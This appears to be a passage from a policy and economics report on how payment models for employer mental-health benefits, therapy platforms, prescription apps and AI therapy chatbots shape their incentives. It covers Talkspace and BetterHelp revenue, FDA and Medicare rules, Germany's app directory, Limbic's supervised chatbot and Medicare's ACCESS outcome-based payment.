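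These predictions are based on the incentives, and no published experiment seems to test them. A vendor that sells the same chatbot to some employers per member and to others per session could check them by comparing how often the chatbot recommends a therapist to users with the same PHQ-9 score under each type of contract.

### Lyra, Spring Health, Ebb and Wysa

Lyra's contracts contain two incentives. Employers pay for access to its platform and a fixed number of sessions per employee, and clients who want more sessions use their health insurance or pay themselves. If the employer's fee doesn't depend on use, each of a Vanderbilt employee's first 12 sessions costs Lyra money, but later sessions may earn it money. Johnson also describes incentives for therapists whose patients improve, which lower the cost of a whole course of treatment. These could encourage therapists to work efficiently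 or to stop too early. In October 2025 Lyra announced its own chatbot for milder problems such as stress and poor sleep, which could spare it the cost of many of those first 12 sessions.

Headspace, best known for its meditation app, launched a chatbot called Ebb in 2024. Ebb asks people how they feel and suggests exercises from Headspace's library. An extra exercise costs Headspace almost nothing, so Headspace has a financial reason to prefer exercises to appointments under a per-member contract. Many employees may prefer them too, since someone who can't sleep before a presentation probably wants a ten-minute exercise that night rather than a therapy appointment the following week.

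Wysa tells members of one insurance scheme to ask their insurer for the Premium version, so it could profit from offering a Lite chatbot that members like but complain is too limited.

Like Lyra, Spring Health sells therapy and coaching to employers and health plans. It has put particular effort into showing that its program saves money.

### Talkspace's move to insurance

Talkspace used to depend much more on individual subscribers. Talkspace's annual figures and Quartr's *Talkspace (TALK) Q1 2026 earnings summary* show how quickly insurers have replaced them:

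| Revenue, in millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers and employee assistance programs | $80.8 | $124.3 | $171.5 | $48.6 |
| Employers, colleges and governments | $33.6 | $38.5 | $39.9 | $9.6 |
| Individual subscribers | $35.6 | $24.8 | $17.5 | $3.5 |
| Total | $150.0 | $187.6 | $228.9 | $61.7 |

Individual subscribers provided 24 percent of Talkspace's revenue in 2023 and under 6 percent in early 2026. Their number fell from 11,700 at the end of 2023 to about 5,000 in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, Talkspace's therapists held 933,000 sessions for people covered by insurers or employee assistance programs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Universal Health Services wants to create something new with Talkspace acquisition* (2026). That was more than in all of 2023.

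Talkspace took in about $106 a session in late 2025, so it has a strong reason to get people to come back. In February, Talkspace (2026) told investors that changes to sign-up and scheduling had raised by 49 percent the number of patients who completed a third session in their first month, though some of that rise presumably came from having more patients. Talkspace also sends clients an AI-generated podcast about their therapy. Those who open an episode between their first and second sessions are 20 percent more likely to complete a second and third, but keen clients would be more likely both to listen and to return.

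These clients may need more sessions. Many people quit therapy before it has had time to work, and Talkspace gives this as the reason its machine learning aims at "member engagement". But in the same passage of its annual report, Talkspace also describes extending how long members stay, without mentioning when they should stop. Its finance chief, Ian Harris, says clients with insurance stay longer than those who pay for themselves. A client who pays $15 a session may continue because the treatment is working, or may drift on for months because it is cheap. Symptom scores at the third, tenth and twentieth sessions would help distinguish these cases.

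The number of "lives covered" is not a useful measure of whether people use an app. Talkspace covered well over 200 million people at the end of 2025, but only 124,000 of those with insurance used it in the last quarter, or roughly one in 1,600. This rate isn't comparable to the 6.1 percent at Vanderbilt, because an employer pays nothing extra for an app to be in its insurer's network.

Talkspace's new owner also sells other health services. Universal Health Services, the largest US provider of behavioral health care, closed its $835 million purchase of Talkspace on August 17, 2026 (Rosanes, *UHS and Talkspace close $835 million deal*). Its chief executive, Marc Miller, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company would immediately refer Talkspace clients who need more care to its other services, and that its hospital patients could continue with Talkspace afterwards.

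Good handovers between hospital and therapist are valuable because people often lose care between the two. But the owner's hospitals took in $2 billion in the first half of 2026, about 16 times as much as Talkspace, so even a small rise in admissions could be worth more to the owner than a large rise in therapy sessions. An obvious check is to compare how often Talkspace clients with similar symptoms entered the owner's hospitals before and after August.

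Talkspace planned to sell its AI guide, Tee, to consumers first and use what it learned there to approach employers. In February, when just under 1,000 people were testing Tee, Harris praised their engagement and retention and called their willingness to share things with it "quite astonishing". An employer that later buys Tee may therefore get a chatbot shaped by what kept individual users coming back, even if the employer pays the same however much its staff use it.

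### BetterHelp follows

BetterHelp started later and is finding the change harder. Its revenue fell 9 percent to $950.4 million in 2025, as Healthcare Dive reports. In the second quarter of 2026 it changed as follows, according to Teladoc Health:

| BetterHelp | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer and other revenue | $238.3 million | $190.9 million |
| Insurance revenue | $2.1 million | $21.8 million |
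| Average paying users | 388,000 | 346,000 |

By late July, BetterHelp's therapists were holding more than 20,000 insured sessions a week. Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift* puts the revenue from these sessions at over $110 million a year, or about $106 a session, the same as at Talkspace. In some markets, 70 to 80 percent of customers wanted to use insurance, and BetterHelp didn't have enough therapists who could accept it. It lost subscribers faster than it could replace them with insured clients.

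BetterHelp took in about $205 a month per paying user that quarter, so an insured client has to attend about twice a month to bring in as much as the average user. A subscriber still pays after skipping a month of appointments, but BetterHelp receives nothing for an insured client who skips a month. Insurance gives BetterHelp a stronger reason to get people into sessions and, unless it can bill for messages, less reason to encourage writing between them. This partly reverses the incentive behind its old practice of paying therapists by the word.

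Teladoc as a whole is also moving from fixed access fees towards payment by the visit. Revenue from access fees fell 9 percent, or $49.5 million, in the second quarter, while other revenue rose 23 percent. Most of the decline probably comes from BetterHelp rather than from employers abandoning per-member contracts. BetterHelp's consumer revenue fell by $47.4 million, which would explain nearly all of the decline if Teladoc counts BetterHelp subscriptions as access fees.

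### Do the programs save money?

Vendors often tell employers that better mental health will pay for itself. The business press commonly cites a return of $4 for every dollar spent, a figure Johnson calls "less scientifically established". At Vanderbilt, hospital admissions for behavioral health fell by 1.8 percent per 1,000 employees. Johnson treats this as evidence that early treatment prevents crises, but the drop is very small. An employer with 50 such admissions a year would have had at most one fewer.

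Spring Health has better evidence of savings. *Return on Investment of Enhanced Behavioral Health Services* (Hawrilenko, Smolka and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each $100 spent on Spring Health's program reduced medical claims by $190. Many of the researchers worked for the company. They compared people who used the program with similar people who didn't. Researchers can match two groups on age, diagnosis and past costs, but they can't easily match them on readiness to change.

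Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, randomly offered a wellness program to some of nearly 5,000 employees at the University of Illinois. Those who took part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits the year before the program began, so comparing them with nonparticipants would have made it look successful. The experiment found no significant effect on medical spending or productivity after more than two years. Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, offered a program at 20 randomly chosen worksites of a warehouse retailer. After 18 months, employees there reported exercising more, but their health spending and absences were no different from those at other sites.

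Neither program was a course of therapy, so these trials don't show that Lyra or Spring Health fails to save money. But they are a reason for employers to distrust comparisons between people who chose a benefit and people who didn't.

Differences between users and non-users are a serious problem for savings guarantees. Suppose a vendor with 500 users promises to save the employer at least its $240,000 fee. If users would have cost $5,500 each in medical claims anyway and everyone else costs $6,000, comparing the two groups gives a "saving" of $250,000, and the vendor meets its guarantee without helping anybody. A comparison with the previous year can mislead too, because people often seek help in a crisis, when their costs are unusually high and likely to fall.

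The employer could avoid this by offering the benefit first to a random half of its staff and comparing everyone in the two halves, but the saving would be too small to detect. A saving of $240,000 is $24 per employee if the whole workforce has the benefit. If yearly medical costs per person have a standard deviation of about $15,000, the margin of error in comparing two groups of 5,000 is almost $600 per employee. No single employer of this size can tell whether the vendor kept its promise. Several hundred employers could pool their results, but whether the guarantee in one contract counts as met depends mostly on the accounting method written into it.

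Some buyers tie payment to things that are easy to count. Talkspace's early "value-based" contracts, which tie payment to performance, measured the time to a first and second appointment and how many people showed up. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, called them "relatively rudimentary". Still, these contracts reward something clients want, and the vendor can't achieve it by choosing healthier clients. Teladoc One, Teladoc's newer program for employers and health plans, ties payment to clinical and financial results, which are harder to measure.

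### What an employer could find out

An employee may reasonably wonder whether her boss will learn what she tells a chatbot the company pays for. Johnson notes that staff were sometimes reluctant to see therapists who worked directly for their employer, which is partly why employers hired outside vendors. But Cohen told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that some people pay for Talkspace themselves because they would rather their employer didn't know.

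A good contract lets the vendor give the employer only combined figures, as at Vanderbilt, and no names or conversations. US law partly supports this. The health privacy law HIPAA generally applies to a program in the employer's health plan, and bars the plan from giving managers a person's records for job decisions without that person's permission. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can generally receive medical information from a voluntary wellness program only in a combined form that is unlikely to identify anyone. But HIPAA may not cover a chatbot that the employer buys as a perk outside its health plan, which would leave the employee relying more on the contract and the vendor's privacy policy.

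Even combined figures can reveal who uses an app. If a dashboard shows three users in a team of 12 in March, and four in April after one person joins, the manager can reasonably guess that the newcomer is using it. A report that a third of the team's conversations were about "conflict with a manager" would be worse. Employers can prevent most of this by accepting figures only for groups of, say, 100 or more, and topic breakdowns only for the whole company.

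The type of contract affects whether an employer has a reason to ask for users' names. An employer that pays per member can check the bill against its own payroll. One that pays per active user or per session may want proof that the billed use took place, and the simplest proof is a list of the users' names. An independent auditor could check the list instead and tell the employer only whether the total is right.

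## Software paid for as medical treatment

An employer can buy almost any app for its staff, but Medicare and most health insurers generally pay for software as treatment only if a regulator has authorized it, a clinician has prescribed it, and it has a billing code and a set price.

### Authorization

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, so the maker's claims can matter more than the software itself. According to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a tracker published by an app maker, an app sold for managing stress can count as a wellness product, but one marketed as helping to treat an anxiety disorder cannot.

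The FDA described the routes to authorization in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers. A maker can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A new kind of device can take the De Novo route if its risks are low or moderate. High-risk devices need premarket approval.

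People in mental health trials often improve even on a placebo, so makers usually have to test their app against a sham version or another activity. The sham should take as much time and be as easy to use, leaving out only the part that is supposed to help. Such a trial can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of doing something every day, which Therabot's trial couldn't do because it compared the app with a waiting list.

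By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health. None used AI, most needed a prescription, and each was for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

FDA authorization doesn't guarantee strong evidence that a product works. Rejoyn, a six-week program of lessons and exercises for people taking antidepressants, got FDA clearance in March 2024 even though its trial found no statistically significant difference on the main measure. Healthcare Brew reports in *Now that digital therapeutics have Medicare coverage, the real test begins* that some depression symptoms did improve. Insurers can require more evidence than the FDA does, and Aetna lists many of these products as experimental or unproven.

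### Medicare's three codes

In January 2025 Medicare introduced three billing codes for "digital mental health treatment":

| Code | What it pays for | When | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0552 | The app, and teaching the patient to use it | Once per course of treatment | Medicare's regional contractors |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes a clinician spends managing the treatment | Each month | Medicare, nationally |
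| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes | Each month | Medicare, nationally |

Suppose a psychologist is treating a 70-year-old man for depression. She orders an authorized app as part of his treatment plan, buys a course from the maker, shows him how to use it and bills G0552. If she spends 40 minutes the next month reviewing his progress with the app, she bills G0553 and G0554 once each.

The clinician who bills Medicare for an app must be the one who prescribes or orders it, according to *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments* (2025) from Noridian, a regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adds that the clinician must bear the cost of the app and use it alongside ongoing treatment, for the purpose the FDA authorized. These rules exclude people who can't find a therapist,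 even though those people might need an app most.

CMS has set no national price for the app because it considers the products too varied for a single rate. Carrie Nixon, a health lawyer quoted by HealthLeaders, calls the contractors' process opaque and inconsistent, and writes that many companies don't know how to approach them. The uncertainty is a risk for a small practice. If the psychologist buys ten courses at $200 each, she makes $500 if her contractor pays $250 per course and loses $500 if it pays $150. She may not find out which rate applies until she has paid the maker.

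Medicare currently pays for prescription software as a supply that goes with a clinician's services, much as it pays for a drug that a doctor buys and injects. Part of the reason is legal. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, argues that Congress would have to change the law before Medicare could cover the software as a benefit in its own right.

For 2026, CMS extended all three codes to authorized devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It declined to add devices for gastrointestinal conditions or fibromyalgia but might reconsider, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). Most people on Medicare are over 65, so the extension probably matters more as a precedent than for the number of patients it reaches. It came too late for Akili Interactive, which had won authorization for a video game to treat children with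 ADHD. Akili gave up on prescriptions in September 2023 after trouble with insurers and began selling its treatment over the counter.

### Ninety-nine patients

In the first quarter of 2025, clinicians used the new Medicare codes for 99 patients and submitted 184 claims, according to data from the analytics firm Komodo Health in Healthcare Brew's *Data shows growing use of new Medicare codes for digital therapeutics*. Billed visits rose from 48 in January to 85 in March, but even March's rate would come to only about 1,000 a year. The part of Medicare that the codes serve covers about 34 million people, so 99 patients is about one in 340,000.

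No newer count seems to be public. HealthLeaders reported in summer 2025 that CMS claims data also showed limited use. Monthly claims may have grown a lot since then, but from close to zero.

Clinicians have several reasons not to prescribe these apps. Psychologists and social workers aren't used to prescribing, and few mental health practices buy treatments up front and wait for repayment. The fee for managing treatment, billed under code G0553, is also modest. AAPC, an association of medical coders, estimated it at $20.06 in 2025. That covers only the clinician's work, so the full payment is probably higher. But Talkspace takes in about $106 for a therapy session, so a therapist with a full schedule has little financial reason to spend the time on an app instead.

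### Germany's directory

Germany's statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, have to pay for the apps in a directory kept by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices.

A maker can get a permanent listing if a comparative study shows that its app improves patients' health or makes their care work better for them. A maker with only promising early data and a plan for such a study can get a provisional listing for up to a year, which the institute can extend by another year. Insurers pay for provisionally listed apps too. If the maker can't prove a benefit in time, the app leaves the directory.

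A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app, usually for 90 days, and the insurer sends the patient an activation code. Patients with a documented diagnosis can also ask their insurer for a code directly. The insurer pays the maker once the patient has activated the app.

The maker largely sets its own price for the first year. After that it negotiates with the national association of insurers, and an arbitration board decides if they can't agree. The negotiated price is usually much lower, and part of it is supposed to depend on the app's performance. A provisionally listed app can therefore earn more per patient in its first year, when less is known about whether it works, than it does later.

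ATA Action (2025) reports that patients in Germany activated about 225,000 apps in 2023 and 423,000 in 2024. From 2020 to 2024, insurers there paid €234 million for nearly 861,000 activations, or about €272 each. The average number of apps Germans activated per day in 2024 was about six times the total number of claims made under Medicare's codes in their first three months.

The comparison is somewhat skewed in Germany's favor. Mental health is the largest group in its directory, but the totals also include apps for problems such as back pain and tinnitus, and they cover people of all ages. ATA Action uses the figures to argue for similar coverage in the United States. The figures are good evidence that people will start using apps if a doctor can prescribe them and an insurer pays, but they don't show how many people got better.

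### What payment per prescription rewards

In both countries, the maker gets its money when a course starts. Suppose a German app earns €270 per activation, and 10,000 people activate it in a year, of whom 3,000 finish the program:

| Change | Extra revenue |
|---|---|
| 1,000 more people start | €270,000 |
| 3,000 more people finish | €0 |
| Everyone uses the app for twice as long each day | €0 |
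| 1,000 people get a second prescription | €270,000 |

A company paid this way earns as much from somebody who stops after two days as from somebody who completes all 12 weeks, so it has little reason to keep people talking late into the night. It does have reason to hire salespeople who visit doctors, and to make the app easy to prescribe and activate.

The clinician's judgment gives the company some reason to care what happens to patients after they start treatment. A second course usually needs approval from a clinician or insurer, whereas a companion app subscription renews automatically unless the user cancels. Doctors who see patients recover are also more likely to prescribe the app to others, so a recovered patient can be worth more to the maker than one who needs another course. This incentive works only if doctors find out how their patients did. Medicare at least pays clinicians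 monthly fees to check.

### Pear Therapeutics

In 2017 Pear Therapeutics' reSET became the first software of this kind to get FDA authorization. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and the addiction treatment company PursueCare bought reSET and a related program for opioid use disorder.

In a LinkedIn post about Pear's failure, founder and chief executive Corey McCann wrote that clinicians were willing to prescribe the products and that the products worked and saved money, but that insurers could still refuse to pay. He also blamed poor market conditions for growing companies.

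When no one pays for a prescription, the company still bears the cost of persuading a doctor to write it. If doctors write 1,000 prescriptions for a $500 program, but only 600 patients start it and insurers pay for only 300, the company takes in $150,000 rather than $500,000. Hiring more salespeople to visit doctors could then increase its losses.

McCann had an obvious reason to blame insurers rather than Pear's evidence. But Akili ran into the same trouble that year, so Pear's problem wasn't unique. In a study published in 2024, 22 pharmacists and insurance representatives said they were waiting for better evidence or a clearer way to pay. Both sides could be right, because a product can satisfy the FDA without satisfying an insurer that has to choose between it and other treatments.

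### Woebot

Woebot was a self-help chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. People wrote most of its replies in advance, so the company could check them before any user saw them. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025.

Woebot's founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the company shut down its app mainly because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She added that AI was moving faster than the regulators, who hadn't worked out how to handle large language models.

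Woebot's closure suggests that regulation doesn't always protect careful products. Woebot's scripted replies were much easier to test than a modern chatbot's, but the company still couldn't afford to finish the authorization process. It was also competing with ChatGPT, which could talk about anything and didn't need authorization because OpenAI sold it as a general assistant. A company like Woebot could spend years and a great deal of money earning the right to say that its chatbot treats depression, while people with depression were already using ChatGPT.

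### Why authorization favors fixed content

A six-week course of lessons is much the same for every patient, so one trial can test nearly all of it. Open conversations are different each time, so besides running a trial, the maker has to test how the chatbot responds to things that hardly anyone in a trial will mention, such as a plan for suicide.

Makers of authorized apps can get some planned changes approved in advance, but other significant changes may need a new application. Meta's engagement team released a new version of its AI characters every few weeks and checked each with a week-long A/B test. A company that tried this with an authorized therapy app would probably have to explain to the FDA what it was changing and why. Authorization therefore limits how quickly a company can change a chatbot to improve a business metric, though it doesn't ban any particular metric.

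In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, the first software it has cleared with a language model that talks to patients. The clearance suggests how makers can adapt. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under the doctor's plan, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains.

Limbic, which charges British health services for each referral its chatbot handles, has taken a similar approach to therapy. Its US product, Unpacked, phones patients and uses an AI voice to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes how Limbic surrounds a general language model with other software. Before the model answers, this software checks for danger, estimates the patient's state of mind and uses a decision tree based on a therapy manual to pick a technique.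 It also checks the model's reply before the patient hears it. A clinician reviews the sessions and can take over.

One of the checks seems to predict whether a reply will keep the patient in treatment, much as Chai predicted whether a user would keep writing. Another seems to predict whether the reply will improve symptoms more than average. Using both should be safer than using the first alone, but neither is very accurate. They scored 0.59 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms. The check for suicidal thoughts and risk to others scored 0.69, which means it would miss about three in ten dangerous messages if misses and false alarms were equally common. This helps explain why Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts and has clinicians supervise the rest.

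In a trial, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a plain language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led the sessions. Limbic's version scored 4.5 for therapeutic skill, compared with 3.2 for the plain models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The trial tested four language models, and their scores were more alike inside Limbic's software.

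These are impressive results for a tightly controlled chatbot. But skill in a single session doesn't show that a chatbot helps people recover, and the volunteers had everyday concerns such as worry or low mood rather than a diagnosis. A trial that followed patients' PHQ-9 scores over a full course of treatment would be much better evidence.

### Therapy chatbots in late 2026

The FDA hasn't authorized any generative AI product to treat a mental health condition. Moen counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list on September 29, 2026, and none was such a product. The closest recent clearance for a psychiatric condition was on July 30 for Motivista, which is prescription software for some symptoms of schizophrenia and isn't a conversational AI.

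In November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who refused ordinary therapy. The advisers were reluctant to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, and they also worried about selling such a chatbot over the counter, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The paper doesn't change any policy (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). One idea in it is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Comments closed on October 19. Patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds (Reuter,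 *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

Some patients can already get AI therapy through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected companies offer unauthorized devices, but only within ACCESS, a Medicare program that ties payment to results. By August 21 the FDA had chosen four companies, including Limbic and SonderMind; SonderMind's app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication (Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). The FDA expects the companies to apply for authorization later, using data from the pilot.

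Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the existing rules predate generative AI (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). His company has set up its own medical group, so it doesn't need to persuade independent therapists to buy its product up front, and it waives patients' share of the cost. This avoids two of the obstacles that have kept use of Medicare's three codes low.

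### Evidence at the price of access

One objection to this route is that people in distress won't wait for a trial. Steptoe notes that, by OpenAI's figures, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. If authorization takes years, those people will use products the FDA has never reviewed for that purpose, and makers of therapy chatbots have good reason to call their products wellness apps instead. Even an authorized app helps few people if Medicare pays for it only through clinicians already treating them.

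Companies made part of this case to the FDA's advisers, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chief executive of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by analyzing people's voices, complained of long reviews and unclear payment. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the FDA had already cleared digital devices on limited evidence and that any AI therapy tool needed rigorous trials.

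Suppose four chatbots could each treat 100,000 people a year at $200 a course, but only one of them works. Paying for all four during a two-year trial would help 200,000 people and spend $120 million treating another 600,000 with chatbots that don't work. Making everyone wait would save that money but leave the 200,000 without help. Waiting makes more sense if the ineffective chatbots would keep people from better treatment, and less sense if those people would otherwise get nothing or use an untested app.

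This example makes provisional payment look attractive, as long as payment ends for products that fail. Germany sets a deadline for its provisional listings. In its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, FDA asks companies for a timetable, performance goals and a plan for analyzing the results, but it may also waive its usual requirements for informed consent and ethics review. That is a lot to waive for an unproven depression treatment, even with a clinician supervising.

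Evidence and access also conflict less than the objection implies. Pear had authorization, but its patients still lost access because insurers wouldn't pay. Stronger trials might have persuaded some insurers to cover its products. If more patients want Unpacked than Limbic's clinicians can supervise, the company could choose at random who starts now and who starts in three months, while everyone continues their usual care. Comparing the two groups' symptoms would test the treatment without reducing the number of people who get it.

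## Payment for improvement

Under Medicare's billing codes and Germany's directory, payment for an app is triggered when a patient starts using it. Under outcome-based pricing, the company receives some of its money only after the patient improves. If its chatbot kept a patient talking every night and left her more depressed, the company could lose income.

Medicare is testing payment for improvement in ACCESS, a ten-year program that began on July 5, 2026. It covers several groups of chronic conditions, one of which is depression and anxiety. Patients in traditional Medicare can join through a doctor's referral or sign up directly with a participating company.

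### The case for paying for results

In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025) argue that paying for activities can limit innovation and raise costs. Both work for the part of CMS that runs ACCESS. They say that if Medicare pays for results, a care team can use an app, a video call or an office visit, depending on what suits the patient.

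The argument for paying for improvement is especially strong for chatbots. A therapist has time for perhaps 30 clients a week, which limits how much Medicare can spend on sessions, but a chatbot has no such limit. If Medicare paid $20 for each chatbot session and 1,000 patients had one every day, it would owe $7.3 million a year even if nobody felt better. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives this risk as a reason not to extend ordinary fees to such care. It adds that software costs little for each extra patient, so a company can better afford to go unpaid when treatment fails.

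Advocates also expect that paying for results will help care reach more people. Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer, told Fierce Healthcare that AI agents could talk to nearly every patient who needs help managing a condition, while clinics now have time only for those at high risk. He said Medicare would be "buying outcomes that are tightly defined".

### Two scores and a threshold

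CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rules until the end of 2027. For depression and anxiety, a company can earn up to $180 for a patient's first year and up to $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80 percent of this, or $144 in the first year, and the patient owes the other $36 unless the company waives it for everyone. Medicare pays $12 a month, about the price of a companion app, for the first six months. CMS withholds the remaining $72 until the year ends and it has checked the company's results.

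A company gets the full amount if at least 50 percent of its patients meet their targets on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. A patient who starts at 10 or more on a questionnaire must finish at least 5 points lower on the PHQ-9 or 4 points lower on the GAD-7. A patient who starts below 10 on a questionnaire only has to finish below 10 on it. The company can earn the first-year price only for a patient who starts at 10 or more on at least one of the two questionnaires.

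Here is how four invented patients would count:

| PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Success? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 → 11 | 12 → 8 | Yes | Both scores fell far enough |
| 24 → 19 | 5 → 9 | Yes | Depression fell by 5, and anxiety is still below 10 |
| 16 → 5 | 12 → 9 | No | Anxiety fell by only 3 |
| 12 → 8 | 5 → 5 | No | Depression fell by only 4 |

The second patient is still quite depressed and has become more anxious, while the third has almost no depression left. CMS describes its targets as the smallest change that matters to patients rather than the goal of treatment, so a few odd cases like these are to be expected. The company must also ask patients how much better or worse they feel overall, but a patient who answers "very much worse" can still count as a success.

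The targets reset each year. A woman who went from 22 to 16 in her first year has to reach 11 in her second, when the company gets half as much for treating her. If she went from 22 to 6, she only has to stay below 10. The company can earn up to $90 a year for keeping her well if she agrees to stay enrolled, whereas a subscription company usually loses the income from a customer who gets well.

### What 1,000 patients bring in

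Suppose 1,000 patients join a company that waives their share of the cost, and all of them stay for the first year. If s is the share who meet every target, CMS's formula gives

payment = $144,000 × s/0.5

with a maximum of $144,000 and a minimum of half that.

| Successes | Medicare pays | Extra income from one more success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $72,000 | $0 |
| 250 | $72,000 | $288 |
| 400 | $115,200 | $288 |
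| 500 | $144,000 | $0 |
| 800 | $144,000 | $0 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 brings in twice Medicare's full payment for one patient, and successes outside that range add nothing. A company on course for 490 successes therefore has a strong reason to phone patients who are close to their targets. A company on course for 600 could neglect 100 of the patients who would have met their targets and still be paid the same.

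A company in the program whose patients all stayed depressed would still keep half its fee for the year, although CMS could then remove it. Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, a pitch to groups of doctors, wrongly says that participants "earn only when patients measurably improve".

CMS chose a threshold because some patients drop out or don't get better no matter what a company does. It originally planned to raise the threshold after a company's first year. With a 70 percent threshold, each success between the 350th and the 700th would be worth about $206, so companies would have a reason to help more people, though a weaker one for each person.

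Medicare could instead pay $72 per patient plus $144 for every success. That would cost the same $144,000 at 500 successes, and the company would earn more for each patient it helped. But 800 successes would cost Medicare $187,200, which the fixed maximum prevents.

### Who joined at these prices

Talkspace takes in roughly $106 per session, and at that rate $144 buys less than one and a half sessions. Software has to provide most of the care, because even if a company spent all of the $144,000 on one therapist with 1,200 hours a year for patients, each patient would get only 72 minutes.

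"The economics just don't work," Anh Kremer, an executive at the Minnesota provider Sagent Behavioral Health, said in Becker's Behavioral Health. Participants also can't bill Medicare's ordinary fees for enrolled patients. A therapy company that could otherwise bill ten sessions at $106 each would give up $1,060 for at most $180, so it has a reason to enroll mainly people who wouldn't have come for many sessions.

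Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that two large digital health companies, Omada Health and Hinge Health, chose not to apply, and that Sword wasn't taking part either. Omada's president, Wei-Li Shao, supports paying for outcomes but said the rates don't cover the cost of good care.

Other companies think the low rates are meant to make care more efficient. Brandon Ballinger, who co-founded the heart health startup Empirical Health, told Fierce Healthcare that companies should "stop whining" and learn to deliver care more efficiently. Ashul Govil, the medical director of Story Health, another participant, was less sure. He said most of the first 150 companies had never really delivered care or shown results for patients.

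According to DistilINFO, 85 of those 150 signed up to treat depression and anxiety, and 17 of the 85 treat nothing else. The 17 include Headspace, Limbic Care, Jimini Health and Wysa's April Health. Nearly 200 organizations were taking part in the whole program by its launch in July, and *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* (O'Reilly) names several of them. Insurers with 165 million members have agreed to align with Medicare's approach, so its rules could eventually affect care well beyond Medicare.

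The program is still growing. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) told pharmacists in late November that Medicare patients were getting letters about it. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS will add substance use disorders and three other groups of conditions in spring 2027. No success rates are available yet because companies can't submit a final depression or anxiety score until about six months after a patient joins. They can submit the first patients' final scores in early January 2027 at the earliest and have until early September to do so.

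### Improvement that would have happened anyway

Many people who look for help would feel better a few months later without it. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale in four weeks, compared with 6.13 for the chatbot's users.

If individual changes in that trial followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 59 percent of the Therabot group and about 32 percent of the waiting list would have met Medicare's depression target. If that were the only target, a company would have earned about $92,000 for 1,000 patients on a waiting list, and treating them with Therabot would have added only $52,000. The anxiety target would make success rarer in both groups, but ACCESS patients have much longer than four weeks to recover, which probably makes success without treatment more common.

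Scores can also fall when nothing about the patient has changed. Suppose a man's score is usually around 12. If he signs up after two bad weeks with a score of 15 and answers again after two good weeks with a score of 9, he will be recorded as improving by 6 points. This is called regression to the mean, in which an unusually high score is likely to be followed by a more typical one. ACCESS admits people partly because their scores are high, so many will join during an unusually bad month.

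A company could make this worse by choosing when to give the questionnaire. It has 60 days from enrollment to submit a starting score, and the questionnaire can be up to 15 days old. The company could have a patient answer twice and submit the higher score, although CMS might treat that as manipulation.

Patients fill in both questionnaires themselves, often in the company's own app. They may overstate their improvement to please a chatbot they have grown fond of, or because they worry that an honest answer will end the service. This would raise the company's income even though the company did not cause it.

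### Reporting success early

In the first version of the rules, companies had to submit a patient's final scores at the end of the year, even if she had met her targets sooner, to make sure the improvement had lasted. CMS now lets companies submit final scores for depression and anxiety up to 180 days early, and a patient who gets worse afterwards still counts as a success.

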